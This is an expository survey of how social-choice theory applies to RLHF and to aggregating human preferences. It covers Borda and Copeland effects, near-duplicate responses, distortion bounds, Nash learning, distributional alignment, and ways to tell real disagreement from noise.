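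Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red gets 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins although three of the five like blue best. Solving the equations above gives scores of about 0.31 for red, 0 for blue and −1.24 for green, and these scores misjudge every contest:

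| Contest | People who prefer the first colour | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Red against green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue against green | 60% | 78% |
| Red against blue | 40% | 58% |

The model's totals are right, since red's two shares add up to 140% in both columns and blue's add up to 120%. But the model wrongly predicts that red beats blue. If a language model starts equally likely to name each colour, training with $k = 1$ would make it say red 51% of the time and blue 38%. With $k = 10$, it would say red 95% of the time.

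Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using 2,048 simulated comparisons. After RLHF, the model almost always answered red, but when they removed green from the options, it almost always answered blue.

They are too quick to regard red's win as a plain failure. Two of the five people put blue last and nobody puts red last, so red has the broad acceptance that Borda's defenders value. Halpern and colleagues describe the usual complaint that rewarding broad acceptance favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. On a moral question, the bland response may be a fair compromise or an evasion that satisfies nobody.

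The last stage of training can shrink a minority's share further. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model has a built-in bias that in extreme cases leads to *preference collapse*, where the model gives nearly all its probability to a few favoured responses.

### How cleaning the data changes the rule

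Some developers show each pair of responses to several annotators and keep only the majority's answer. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems do this on purpose, treating the minority's answers as noise. This changes the voting rule from Borda to Copeland, because a 3–2 result then counts as much as a 5–0 one.

Among the five people, blue beats both red and green by 3 to 2, so blue wins in the cleaned data. On the panel of 100 described earlier, training on everyone's answers would favour permission with limits, while training on majority verdicts would favour full permission, even though the panellists' opinions are the same in both cases. Taking the majority's answer makes sense if the minority misread the prompt, but if they disagreed on moral grounds, it removes their view from the data, along with any evidence that someone held it.

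This helps explain why researchers have described RLHF in conflicting ways. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) likens it to Copeland's rule. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) proves that, under assumptions it calls mild, RLHF selects the Condorcet winner when there is one. That result assumes that a single person labels each pair, as *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) explains. The "majority" on a pair is then one person's answer, so the guarantee seems to concern the recorded labels more than the population. For data with several labels per pair, *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* proposes a small change to the fitting procedure that guarantees the same result.

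### Near-duplicate responses

A candidate's Borda total depends on which other candidates are on the list. In an election, officials decide who is on the list, but in RLHF the candidates are answers that an AI model usually writes, and it may write the same answer many times in slightly different words.

Suppose someone adds three more shades of red to the list of colours. Everyone ranks the four reds next to each other, where red was before, and picks at random when comparing two of them. Red's average win rate falls from 70% to 58% while blue's stays at 60%, so blue now wins even though nobody has changed their mind about red, blue or green. Red had led because it beat green 5–0, and that is now only one of its five contests.

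Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that under standard reward fitting, adding a near-copy of one response can substantially change the scores of others. They also tested this with the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The reward model scored romantic descriptions highest at first, but scored descriptions of art highest after they added near-copies to the data.

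Their remedy is to weight each response by the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other on the list. Two near-copies then roughly share the weight one would have had alone. With these weights, the near-copies hardly changed the scores in the Paris test. The drawback is that somebody has to define closeness. Advice that calls the manager's hiring plan "legal" differs by two letters from advice that calls it "illegal", and a measure that treated them as copies would hide the disagreement that matters. Procaccia and colleagues also don't claim to know how often near-copies cause trouble in practice.

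### When a reward model overrules everyone

If each response has its own adjustable score, the fitted model gives a response that everyone prefers to another the higher score. Real reward models instead score every response using one formula with shared parameters, which lets them judge responses that no annotator has seen.

In an extreme case, a reward model can contradict a preference that every annotator shares. Suppose the model scores responses only by length, adding or subtracting a fixed number of points per word, and training sets that number. Every annotator prefers a 100-word answer to a 110-word one, and prefers a 500-word answer to both. If the model rewards length, it gets the two comparisons with large differences in length right and the one with a small difference wrong. This is the best available fit, so the model ranks the 110-word answer above the 100-word one.

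More realistic reward models, with more features, can have the same problem. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and colleagues (2024) about models that add up weighted features. It shows that, with Bradley–Terry and a wide class of similar fitting methods, the fitted model reverses the unanimous preference of some populations. This can happen even if each annotator's own preferences fit the model's form. Hollender and Kraiczy have since extended the result to more flexible models. These proofs show that such populations exist but don't measure how common the failure is. It is still a serious defect, because every standard voting rule respects unanimity when it has the full rankings.

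### Lost strength of feeling

Comparisons, like rankings, leave out how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that builds an assistant for college applicants and asks its customers, most of them well off, which information they find helpful. Most would rather read about things other than Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the trained assistant mentions the grants less. The majority gains slightly, and poorer students may not learn how to afford college.

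Collecting more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't necessarily show which response gives people more satisfaction on average. Suppose that response A beats response B 60% of the time. Everyone might prefer A by 0.4 points, or 70% of people might prefer A by 1.8 points while 30% prefer B by 10. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, both populations produce this result, but in the second one B gives more satisfaction on average. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no method can always recover a population's average scores from pooled comparisons, even with two people, two responses and unlimited data.

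Gölz and colleagues measure how much this can cost. They define a method's *distortion* as a worst-case ratio:

$$\text{distortion} = \text{largest possible value of } \frac{\text{best achievable average satisfaction}}{\text{average satisfaction the method achieves}}.$$

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that the method might achieve only half of what was possible. They put satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that each person follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their own satisfactions, multiplied by a number $\beta$. The larger $\beta$ is, the more reliably people choose the response they like better. For large $\beta$ and unlimited data, they prove these bounds:

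| Method | No penalty for drifting | Limited drift from the old model |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least about $\beta/2$ | At least about $\beta/2$ |
| Nash learning (explained below) | About $\beta/2$ | About $\beta/2$ |
| RLHF | Between about $\beta$ and a multiple of $\beta^2$ | At least exponential in $\beta$, and unlimited for some ways of choosing pairs |

The more precise form of the lower bound for any method is

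$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is 2.5 when $\beta = 5$ and 1.08 when $\beta = 1$. Oddly, then, less reliable choices allow better results. People who hardly care choose almost at random, and people who care a lot don't, so the pooled results contain some information about strength. On the panel of 100, full permission beats permission with limits by 51 to 49 if everyone always picks the policy they rated higher. If we divide the ratings by ten and set $\beta = 5$, the 51 who slightly prefer full permission would pick it only 62% of the time. Permission with limits would then win by 62 to 38.

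Later work has narrowed the scope of the exponential figure for RLHF. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) show that it comes from a mismatch between the responses that annotators compared and the responses that the model was likely to write before training. Without this mismatch, the distortion of a version of RLHF that caps extreme scores grows only in proportion to $\beta$, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. This suggests that developers should collect comparisons of responses from the model they are about to train, instead of reusing comparisons of another model's responses.

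Distortion matters most to someone who already accepts average satisfaction as the goal. Adler's doubts about counting strength of feeling in moral disputes also apply here, and distortion doesn't measure how the worst-served people fare.

Asking each person for slightly more can recover much of the missing information. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under some conditions on how preferences vary, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to identify the mix of views in a population. With only one comparison each, general indifference looks the same as an even split between people with strong opposing preferences. Asking people to choose the best of three responses can also work, and the time someone takes to answer may indicate how much they care. Asking for more makes tasks longer, and linked comparisons require records of which answers came from the same person.

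### Reward models that keep the disagreement

Other remedies change what the reward model learns. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, which estimates a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The method detected that the two standards conflicted, although its input did not include which standard each rater had used. Judging each response by the low end of its range also made the reward model much less likely to favour "jailbroken" responses, which a chatbot gives after a user has tricked it into ignoring its safety training.

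Like a single rating, a wide range doesn't show what caused it, which may be moral disagreement, carelessness or, as here, different instructions. Somebody must also decide how to use the range. Going by the low end is a cautious policy, similar to maximin, but it could block a response that most people have good reason to want.

MaxMin-RLHF, proposed by Chakraborty and colleagues in 2024, applies maximin to groups. It fits a separate reward model to each group of annotators with similar preferences, then trains the language model to raise the score of the worst-off group. This prevents a small group's preferences from being lost in the average. However, the method has to compare scores between groups, and Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. Adding two points to every score in a group's reward model changes none of its predictions, because they depend only on the differences between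 scores.

Adding the same amount to all of one group's reward scores can change who counts as worst off. Suppose the ratings of the three blocs on the panel of 100 are their reward scores. Maximin selects permission with limits, where the lowest score is 3. If we add two points to all the scores of the bloc of 51, it selects refusal, where the lowest score is then 4. The developer therefore has to put the groups on a common scale by some other means, because the comparisons can't show which scale is right.

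A third approach, from Halpern, Micha, Procaccia and Shapira (2025), does not use groups. It fits a small set of weighted reward models whose disagreements match the population's. If 60% of people prefer one response to another, models with 60% of the total weight should score that response higher. For the five people and their colours, the set could contain one model that ranks red, green, blue, with a weight of 40%, and another that ranks blue, red, green, with a weight of 60%.

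A set of views fitted to people's comparisons can match how they split on every pair and still misdescribe what they think. If half of a population ranks three colours red, green, blue and the other half ranks them in reverse, every pair splits evenly. The pairs also split evenly if half ranks the colours green, red, blue and the other half ranks them in reverse. A developer who sees only the splits can't tell these two populations apart, so the fitted set might contain no view that anybody holds.

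The set of models also leaves the final choice of response open. Halpern and colleagues note that an assistant could show several responses, combine them into a consensus statement, match a response to the user's stated views or pick one of the models at random. Showing several responses suits a question about whether an act is wrong, but it is less suitable when the user wants help with the act.

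### Lotteries and Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback avoids scores altogether. It builds on a voting rule called *maximal lotteries*, which selects a set of probabilities for the options. Let $m(y,z)$ be the share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$ minus the share who prefer $z$ to $y$. A lottery $\ell$ is maximal if, for every other lottery $q$,

$$\sum_{y,z} \ell(y)\, q(z)\, m(y,z) \geq 0.$$

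If we draw one option from $\ell$ and one from any other lottery, a random person will choose the one from $\ell$ at least half the time. Such a lottery always exists. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability. In Condorcet's three-person cycle, each option gets a third of the probability.

In Nash learning, the lotteries are language models. The developer trains a model against versions of itself, aiming for responses that people would prefer to any rival model's at least half the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues used such a method on Gemma 2 2B. The trained model almost always answered blue, whether or not green was an option. When the simulated preferences formed a cycle, it named each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on green. The experiment demonstrates the theory clearly, but choosing among three one-word answers is far simpler than writing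 a response to a moral question.

A maximal lottery gives minorities a share of the probability only when no option beats all the others. If everyone on the panel of 100 always picks the policy they rated higher, the lottery gives full permission a probability of 100%, despite its slim majority. Nash learning has a better worst-case guarantee than Borda, but on this profile it picks the policy with the lowest average rating, while Borda picks one with an average close to the highest. Exact copies of a response don't affect maximal lotteries, but near-copies can.

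Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let the model give different groups different lotteries to serve minorities better. Groups can overlap, and each gets the same worst-case guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.28 under Nash learning, so its best single lottery would have given it 28% more satisfaction. The new method reduced the worst-served group's distortion to 1.08.

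The developer has to list the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to, during training and afterwards. Reaching the same accuracy for a group that makes up 1% of users also takes about ten times as many comparisons in total as for one that makes up 10%. Coffee is an easy case because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else. If a group of managers wants help avoiding women applicants, giving the managers what they prefer doesn't resolve the moral disagreement, because the applicants have a stake too. Halpern and colleagues add that personalised models may reinforce people's existing views.

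### Matching the public's spread of answers

*Distributional alignment* aims for a model that gives each answer as often as the public does. For example, one American survey asked how much priority the government should give to spending more on education. About 54% called it a top priority, 34% important but not a top priority, 8% a lower priority and 4% something that shouldn't be done. The model would give the four answers in those proportions.

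Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small Meta model, on about 70% of 1,506 such questions. Jo measured how far the model's answers would have to move along the scale of options to match the public's. After training, the average distance was 0.13 on questions the model hadn't seen, compared with 0.22 across the dataset before training. Adjusting only the randomness of the original model's answers, by the same amount for every question, reduced the distance to 0.17. Training on one topic also brought the model's answers closer to public opinion on nearly all the others.

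The side effects were hard to predict. The model trained on opinion surveys got worse at general-knowledge questions on almost every topic that Jo reports. Jo trained another copy on questions from *Family Feud*, a game show where contestants guess the most common answers given by 100 people. That copy improved at general knowledge but cut off about a third of its stories early and told jokes without punchlines. Larger models might be less affected, but these results suggest that developers should test abilities that seem unrelated to the survey.

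A model that matches the distribution of public opinion is useful for predicting a poll. The case for using one as an assistant is weaker, because people who state their views in a survey aren't asking for an assistant that picks its moral stance at random. If 30% of the public would help the manager with the hiring plan, a perfectly matched assistant would help in about three conversations out of ten, and a manager it refused could keep asking until it helped.

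## When does an average hide disagreement that matters?

On the panel of 100 people choosing an AI assistant's policy, refusing the request (R) and permitting it with limits (L) have similar average ratings. The ratings behind those averages look quite different:

| Policy | Ratings out of 10 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 51 people at 2, 20 at 6, 29 at 10 | 5.12 | 3.47 |
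| L | 29 people at 3, 51 at 5, 20 at 7 | 4.82 | 1.39 |

The average describes L fairly well, since half the panel rated it 5 and nobody is more than 2.2 points from the average. For R, 80 of the 100 panellists are more than three points from the average. A company that saw only the averages would conclude that the public is lukewarm about both policies, and would be surprised by the opposition of the 51 people who rated refusal at 2.

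A bigger survey wouldn't correct this, because it would only give a more precise estimate of a rating that hardly anyone holds. The likely error in an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size, so for R it falls from 0.35 with 100 people to 0.035 with 10,000.

### What measures of spread miss

The standard deviation is the square root of the *variance*, which is the average squared distance from the mean:

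$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \mu)^2.$$

The standard deviation separates R from L, but it doesn't show how the ratings cluster. If half of a panel rates a policy 3 and half rates it 7, the standard deviation is 2. It is also 2 if, in a panel of 100, 84 people rate the policy 5, eight rate it 0 and eight rate it 10. The first panel is split into two camps, while most of the second panel agrees.

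A distribution is *bimodal* if it has two peaks with a dip between them. In R, 51 people gave low ratings, 20 gave middle ratings and 29 gave high ratings, so R is bimodal. L has a single peak in the middle. Checking for two peaks would flag the panel split between 3 and 7, but also a panel split between 5 and 7, whose members barely disagree. Peaks can also appear by chance in a small sample.

A *polarisation* measure takes account of both the size of the camps and the distance between them. The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed a family of these in 1994. If $s_i$ is the share of people who give the rating $x_i$, one member of the family is

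$$0.4 \sum_i \sum_j s_i^2\, s_j\, |x_i - x_j|.$$

When the panel answers on a scale from 0 to 10, this measure is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if half the panel answers 0 and half answers 10. Squaring $s_i$ gives extra weight to large camps, on the theory that people identify with others who share their view.

| Ratings | Standard deviation | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| R | 3.47 | 0.54 |
| L | 1.39 | 0.20 |
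| Half at 3, half at 7 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 84% at 5, 8% at 0, 8% at 10 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Equal shares at every rating from 0 to 10 | 3.16 | 0.13 |

The square matters a lot. Two people drawn at random differ by about 3.6 points on average in both R and the even spread, but only R has large camps.

This measure treats each distinct rating as a separate group, however close two ratings are. Suppose half of a panel gives a rating of 0 and half gives 10, and then half of each group moves one point towards the middle. The score drops from 1 to 0.475, although the two sides are almost as far apart as before. An analyst can avoid this by merging nearby ratings, but has to decide which ratings count as nearby.

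If the survey recorded who the panellists are, the variance can also be divided into two parts:

$$\sigma^2 = \underbrace{\sum_g s_g\, \sigma_g^2}_{\text{within groups}} + \underbrace{\sum_g s_g\, (\mu_g - \mu)^2}_{\text{between groups}},$$

where group $g$ has a share $s_g$ of the panel, an average $\mu_g$ and a variance $\sigma_g^2$. Suppose the 50 panellists who live in cities give R an average of 3.2 and the 50 who live in the country give it 7.04. The difference between the groups then accounts for 31% of the variance in R. If the analyst instead splits the same panel by age, and the young average 5.04 and the old 5.20, the difference accounts for less than 0.1%. A low figure therefore shows only that the recorded groups don't line up with the disagreement. The panel is just as divided either way.

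The aggregation rule could also take the spread into account. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) consider a score that subtracts a multiple $\alpha$ of the standard deviation from the average. R scores higher than L when $\alpha = 0$, but lower once $\alpha$ passes about 0.14. At $\alpha = 0.5$, L scores 4.13 and R scores 3.39.

Subtracting $\alpha$ times the standard deviation from the average appeals to people who don't want to leave half of the panel unhappy, but it penalizes unusual enthusiasm in the same way as unusual misery. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and all 100 people on a panel rate a policy 2, so its score is 2. Then 90 people raise their rating to 3 and ten raise theirs to 10. The average rises to 3.7 but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 2.1, so the score falls to 1.6, even though everyone likes the policy more.

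### Indifference or two camps?

When people choose between two options, a 50-50 result is as ambiguous as an average of 5. Halpern and colleagues imagine a response that gives everyone a satisfaction of 2, and another that gives half the population 3 and the other half 1. People would split evenly between these, but they would also split evenly between two responses that both give everyone 2, because they would have no reason to prefer either.

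Near-ties in public opinion sometimes reflect disagreement rather than indifference. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% wanted to keep the privileges of Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) and 48% wanted equal treatment regardless of race or religion. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia supported equal treatment.

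Let $p$ be the chance that a particular person chooses A over B. If each person answers once, the survey estimates only the population's average $p$. That average is 50% if everyone chooses at random with equal probability, and also if half the people always choose A and half always choose B, so one comparison per person can't distinguish the two cases.

If each person answers the same question twice, the survey also estimates the average of $p^2$, which is the share of people who choose A both times. Subtracting the square of the average $p$ gives the variance of $p$ across people:

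| Population | Choose A the first time | Choose A both times | Give the same answer twice | Variance of $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone indifferent | 50% | 25% | 50% | 0 |
| Two camps with mild preferences | 50% | 30% | 61% | 0.05 |
| Two camps that never waver | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0.25 |

The middle row uses the Bradley–Terry formula with a one-point preference on each side. This method assumes that people don't change their minds between answers or repeat their first answer to be consistent. The analyst must also know which answers came from the same person.

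The second comparison can also be between different responses. In one population, half the people might want answers to be as blunt as possible and half as gentle as possible. In another, half might want long answers and half short ones. Both populations split evenly on any pair of responses that differ in both bluntness and length. Suppose each person sees two such pairs, and response A is blunter and longer than B in the first but blunter and shorter in the second. Everyone in the first population then chooses the same letter twice, while everyone in the second switches.

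Ge and colleagues prove a general version of this. They represent each response as a list of numbers and assume that a person's satisfaction is a weighted sum of those numbers. They also assume that a surveyor can sample people at random from a large population and find a pair of responses that differ in any chosen direction. Then two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of people's weights, while one isn't enough to identify even the spread of the weights. One comparison per person is enough if people answer only when their preference is strong.

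More surprisingly, one comparison per person is enough in their model to find the response with the highest average satisfaction. This seems to conflict with Procaccia and colleagues' proof that pooled comparisons don't always reveal average satisfaction. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches a conclusion similar to that of Procaccia and colleagues by adding more and more indifferent people to a population. The indifferent people don't change which response has the highest average, but their random answers eventually obscure everyone else's.

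The results are compatible because Ge and colleagues give every person's list of weights the same total length, so nobody in their model can be indifferent to everything or care twice as much as everyone else. The model therefore assumes an answer to the problem of interpersonal comparability, and the validity of the result depends on that assumption.

Repeated answers from the same person are hard to collect. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) mentions a large dataset with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Even those few may not help, because the same person may want a short answer to one question and a long answer to another.

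### When the average contradicts everyone

An average can also favour an option that every view in it ranks lower. This can happen only when the views' weights differ from one option to the next. If the weights are the same for every option and every view scores $x$ above $y$, their weighted average also scores $x$ above $y$.

*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) gives the example of a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. The robot can save either a store of insulin, which many diabetics may soon need, or one unconscious patient. It combines two moral theories. Act utilitarianism (weight 0.6) judges each act by its consequences. Two-level utilitarianism (weight 0.4) follows a rule if there is one and otherwise calculates the consequences. Both give a higher score to saving the insulin, by 1 to 0 and by 4 to 3.

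The robot has little computing power, so its predictions are unreliable. Szabo and Modgil therefore adjust the weights:

1. Wherever a theory's score for an option depends on a prediction, they multiply the theory's weight for that option by 0.1. This applies to both scores for the insulin and to act utilitarianism's score for the patient. Two-level utilitarianism's score for the patient comes from a simple rule about saving lives, so its weight stays the same.
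2. They rescale the weights for each option so that they add up to 1. For the insulin, 0.06 and 0.04 become 0.6 and 0.4 again. For the patient, 0.06 and 0.4 become 0.13 and 0.87.
3. They use these weights to average the scores.

| Theory | Insulin: score | Insulin: weight | Patient: score | Patient: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.87 |
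| Weighted average | 2.20 | | 2.61 | |

The robot saves the patient even though both theories favour the insulin, and this choice violates Arrow's weak Pareto condition. Szabo and Modgil prove that if the context can change the weights freely, any sufficiently weight-responsive method of combining theories can produce this violation.

They compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each group reverses when the groups are pooled. In the best-known example, the University of California, Berkeley admitted a lower share of women than men overall because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Within departments, the gap mostly disappeared or reversed. In the robot's case, the patient's average comes mainly from the theory that gives high scores to everything.

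Szabo and Modgil think the violation shows the limits of methods that ignore context, and they don't regard it as a flaw. But the result depends on each theory's zero point. Subtracting 3 from both of two-level utilitarianism's scores leaves the insulin one point ahead under that theory, but changes the averages to 1 for the insulin and 0 for the patient. Nothing in the example justifies one zero point over the other, so the reversal seems to reflect the choice of scale more than anything about context.

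An ordinary survey can produce the same reversal by accident if different people rate different options. Suppose strict raters would give L a 3 and P (full permission) a 2, while generous raters would give L a 9 and P an 8. If 80% of L's ratings come from strict raters and 80% of P's come from generous ones, P averages 6.8 and L only 4.2, even though every rater would score L higher. An analyst can prevent this by having each person rate both options, or by weighting the answers so that both options have the same mix of raters.

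### When disagreement is only noise

Some of the spread in any survey comes from carelessness, and it would be a mistake to treat that as a moral divide. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, suggest first looking at what kind of question was asked. If annotators count how often the name "Susan" appears in a document, there is one right answer and any disagreement is error. If they sort pictures, the instructions can settle most cases, but some pictures will be ambiguous. If they judge whether a comment is sexist, they must draw on their own beliefs and experience, and Kraus and Kroll would keep the disagreement as information.

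Stricter instructions can force people to agree without making their answers more useful. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who wrote very detailed rules for rating violence on television. Under these rules, the raters agreed with each other but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as an action series about a Texas Ranger, which few viewers would have agreed with.

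The usual statistic for agreement when not everyone rates every item is *Krippendorff's alpha*:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between two ratings drawn from the whole dataset. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In a study by Kraus and Kroll, 80 people each saw ten of 50 questions to a chatbot and judged whether they called for a subjective or value-based answer. Alpha was 0.21, which is low.

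A low alpha doesn't show why people disagree. Alpha is about 0 if everyone answers yes or no at random, but also if two equal camps give opposite answers to every question and each says yes to half the questions. As with the 50–50 result, asking the same people again would separate these cases, because people answering at random would contradict themselves half the time, while the camps would repeat their answers.

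Kraus and Kroll used the answers to choose between two filters for the chatbot. They scored "yes" as 1, "maybe" as 2 and "no" as 3, averaged the scores for each question, and chose the stricter filter because most averages were close to "yes". This is reasonable for the questions on which people agreed. But an average of 2 could come from 16 people who all said "maybe" or from eight who said "yes" and eight who said "no", and they themselves argue for preserving that distinction.

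In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked participants to choose which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six cases came up in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order. In the larger of the two studies, the 52 people whose answers were analysed stuck to their own usual choice more than 99% of the time on three cases where almost everyone favoured the same patient, and 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial cases.

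This is enough to show that most of the disagreement on those cases wasn't noise. In one of them, 53% of answers favoured one patient and 47% the other. Stability, the share of a person's answers that went to the patient they chose more often, was 86%. Someone who tossed a coin each time would score about 60%. If everyone had shared one preference and wavered from it 14% of the time, the split would have been 86 to 14. To get 53 to 47, roughly 54% of people must usually have favoured one patient and 46% the other.

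Individuals were less predictable than these figures suggest. The researchers fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for 5.8 million possible cases. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of cases, and models of two different people agreed on about 73%. Some of the inconsistency came from the modelling, because models fitted to an imaginary person who always followed one fixed rule agreed on only 89%. Even so, when a survey asks each person only once, some of the apparent disagreement between people will be individuals' own inconsistency.

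People wavered most when their other answers implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims. Haste doesn't seem to explain the wavering, because on the controversial cases people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice (in one case, an average of 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1). The number of differences between the patients didn't explain it either, since one of the most stable cases had as many differences as the controversial ones.

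*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study of 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, people changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. Some gradually based their choices on fewer of the patients' features, while others varied without a clear pattern. The researchers argue that an AI system should follow a considered change of mind and ignore the effects of tiredness, but that choices alone aren't enough to distinguish the two.

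Interviews can help distinguish a change of mind from a lapse of attention. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), when the interviewer asked for their reasons, two participants changed their view on whether a patient's dependents should count. Another came to treat the hours a patient could work as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. In a survey that recorded only their choices before and after, these changes would look the same as lapses of attention. The order of the answers also gives some evidence. Someone who chooses A three times and then B three times has probably changed their mind, while someone who keeps switching probably finds the case close.

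### Undecided people and forced choices

Many surveys don't let people report that they find a case close. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) observes that datasets of human preferences rarely include an "indifferent" option, because the answer seems to contain no useful information about either response. But that option would distinguish a panel with ten people on each side and 80 undecided from a panel with 50 on each side. Without it, if the undecided choose at random, both panels split about 50 to 50.

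*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and AI models answer kidney cases when both may choose to flip a coin. People often chose the coin, and the models rarely did. The researchers then trained four small models on 3,960 human decisions. The trained models chose the coin more often, but usually not in the same cases as people. More than 60% of their coin choices came in cases where the human participant had chosen a patient, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the participant had chosen the coin.

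An undecided answer can mean different things. Dickerson and colleagues also tested other wordings on the models: both patients deserve the kidney, neither does, they are too similar, or more information is needed. A person who thinks both patients deserve the kidney may welcome a coin toss, while someone who needs more information would probably rather wait for it. A survey that offers a single "undecided" box should therefore ask for a reason.

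Forcing a choice can also make people look opposed when each would accept the other's answer. Suppose ten people find both A and B acceptable, but six slightly prefer A and four slightly prefer B. A forced choice would show a 60–40 split, while asking whether each answer is acceptable would show that all ten accept both. On the panel of 100, first choices split 51, 29 and 20, but 71 people rate permission with limits at 5 or higher.

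Chua and colleagues looked for this pattern in Malaysia, using 107 prompts about contested local matters, each with three AI-written answers. Three people from a pool of 20 participants judged the answers to each prompt, and they could accept as many as they liked. On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by two or more of the three judges. This can happen with a question such as when Malaysia gained independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when it joined with other territories to form Malaysia.

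The researchers then counted only the most accepted answer to each prompt. Answer A won 57 prompts, B won 36 and C won 14. When they instead counted every answer that a majority accepted, A had 79 prompts, B had 80 and C had 73. Keeping one winner per prompt made A look dominant and C look marginal, although majorities had accepted them on a similar number of prompts.

The study is small, and its main figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they judged. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support, close to the 79% observed. The result therefore shows that people were willing to accept many answers, but not that those answers reflected distinct points of view. The written reasons that Chua and colleagues collected are better evidence for that. With three judges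 per prompt, ties must also have been common, and A's large lead may partly reflect how the researchers broke them, because B received more acceptances overall. Participants were never forced to choose one answer, so the study shows what a single-winner rule would discard, but not how the same people would have answered a different survey.

Asking people only which answers are acceptable also hides how much they prefer one acceptable answer to another. Someone who finds one answer barely tolerable and another excellent marks both as acceptable. Asking people to rate each answer and give the lowest rating they would accept avoids both errors, but makes the questionnaire longer.

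### Agreement on a word

Measures of spread can also show agreement where there is little. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed written descriptions by 1,500 people from 75 countries of how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most popular request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But some of those who wanted truthfulness meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some meant a willingness to state unpopular views. These can conflict, such as when experts hold the popular view. If these respondents had all rated "truthfulness" at 10, the variance would have been zero.

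On other topics, respondents openly disagreed. Some wanted the system to behave like a human and others wanted it not to, and they were similarly divided over restrictions on what it may say. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale coded a request for a quality as 1, a request for its opposite as −1, and a mixed or unclear mention as 0. An average of these codes could be near zero because people disagreed or because their comments were unclear.

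Some of the apparent disagreement would disappear if people could state conditions. Respondents often distinguished what the system should do by default from what it should do on request, and two people who disagree about the default may both be content if the user can change it. The figures are also uncertain. The answers averaged 40 words, so people may care about values they didn't mention, and two human coders agreed only moderately on how to classify the answers.

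### When averaging is harmless

Averaging works best when people are estimating the same thing and their errors are independent. If 20 people count a crowd, some will count too high and others too low, and the average will usually be closer to the true number than a typical count. The average is less reliable if something biases their counts in the same direction, such as a blocked view of one corner. Averaging one person's answers to a repeated question also reduces noise, as long as the person hasn't changed their mind.

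Averaging is also harmless when nearly everyone agrees. In the uncontroversial kidney cases, more than 99% of answers favoured the same patient, so that patient would get the kidney under the average, the median or a majority vote. People may still differ in how strongly they feel, but those differences don't affect the decision.

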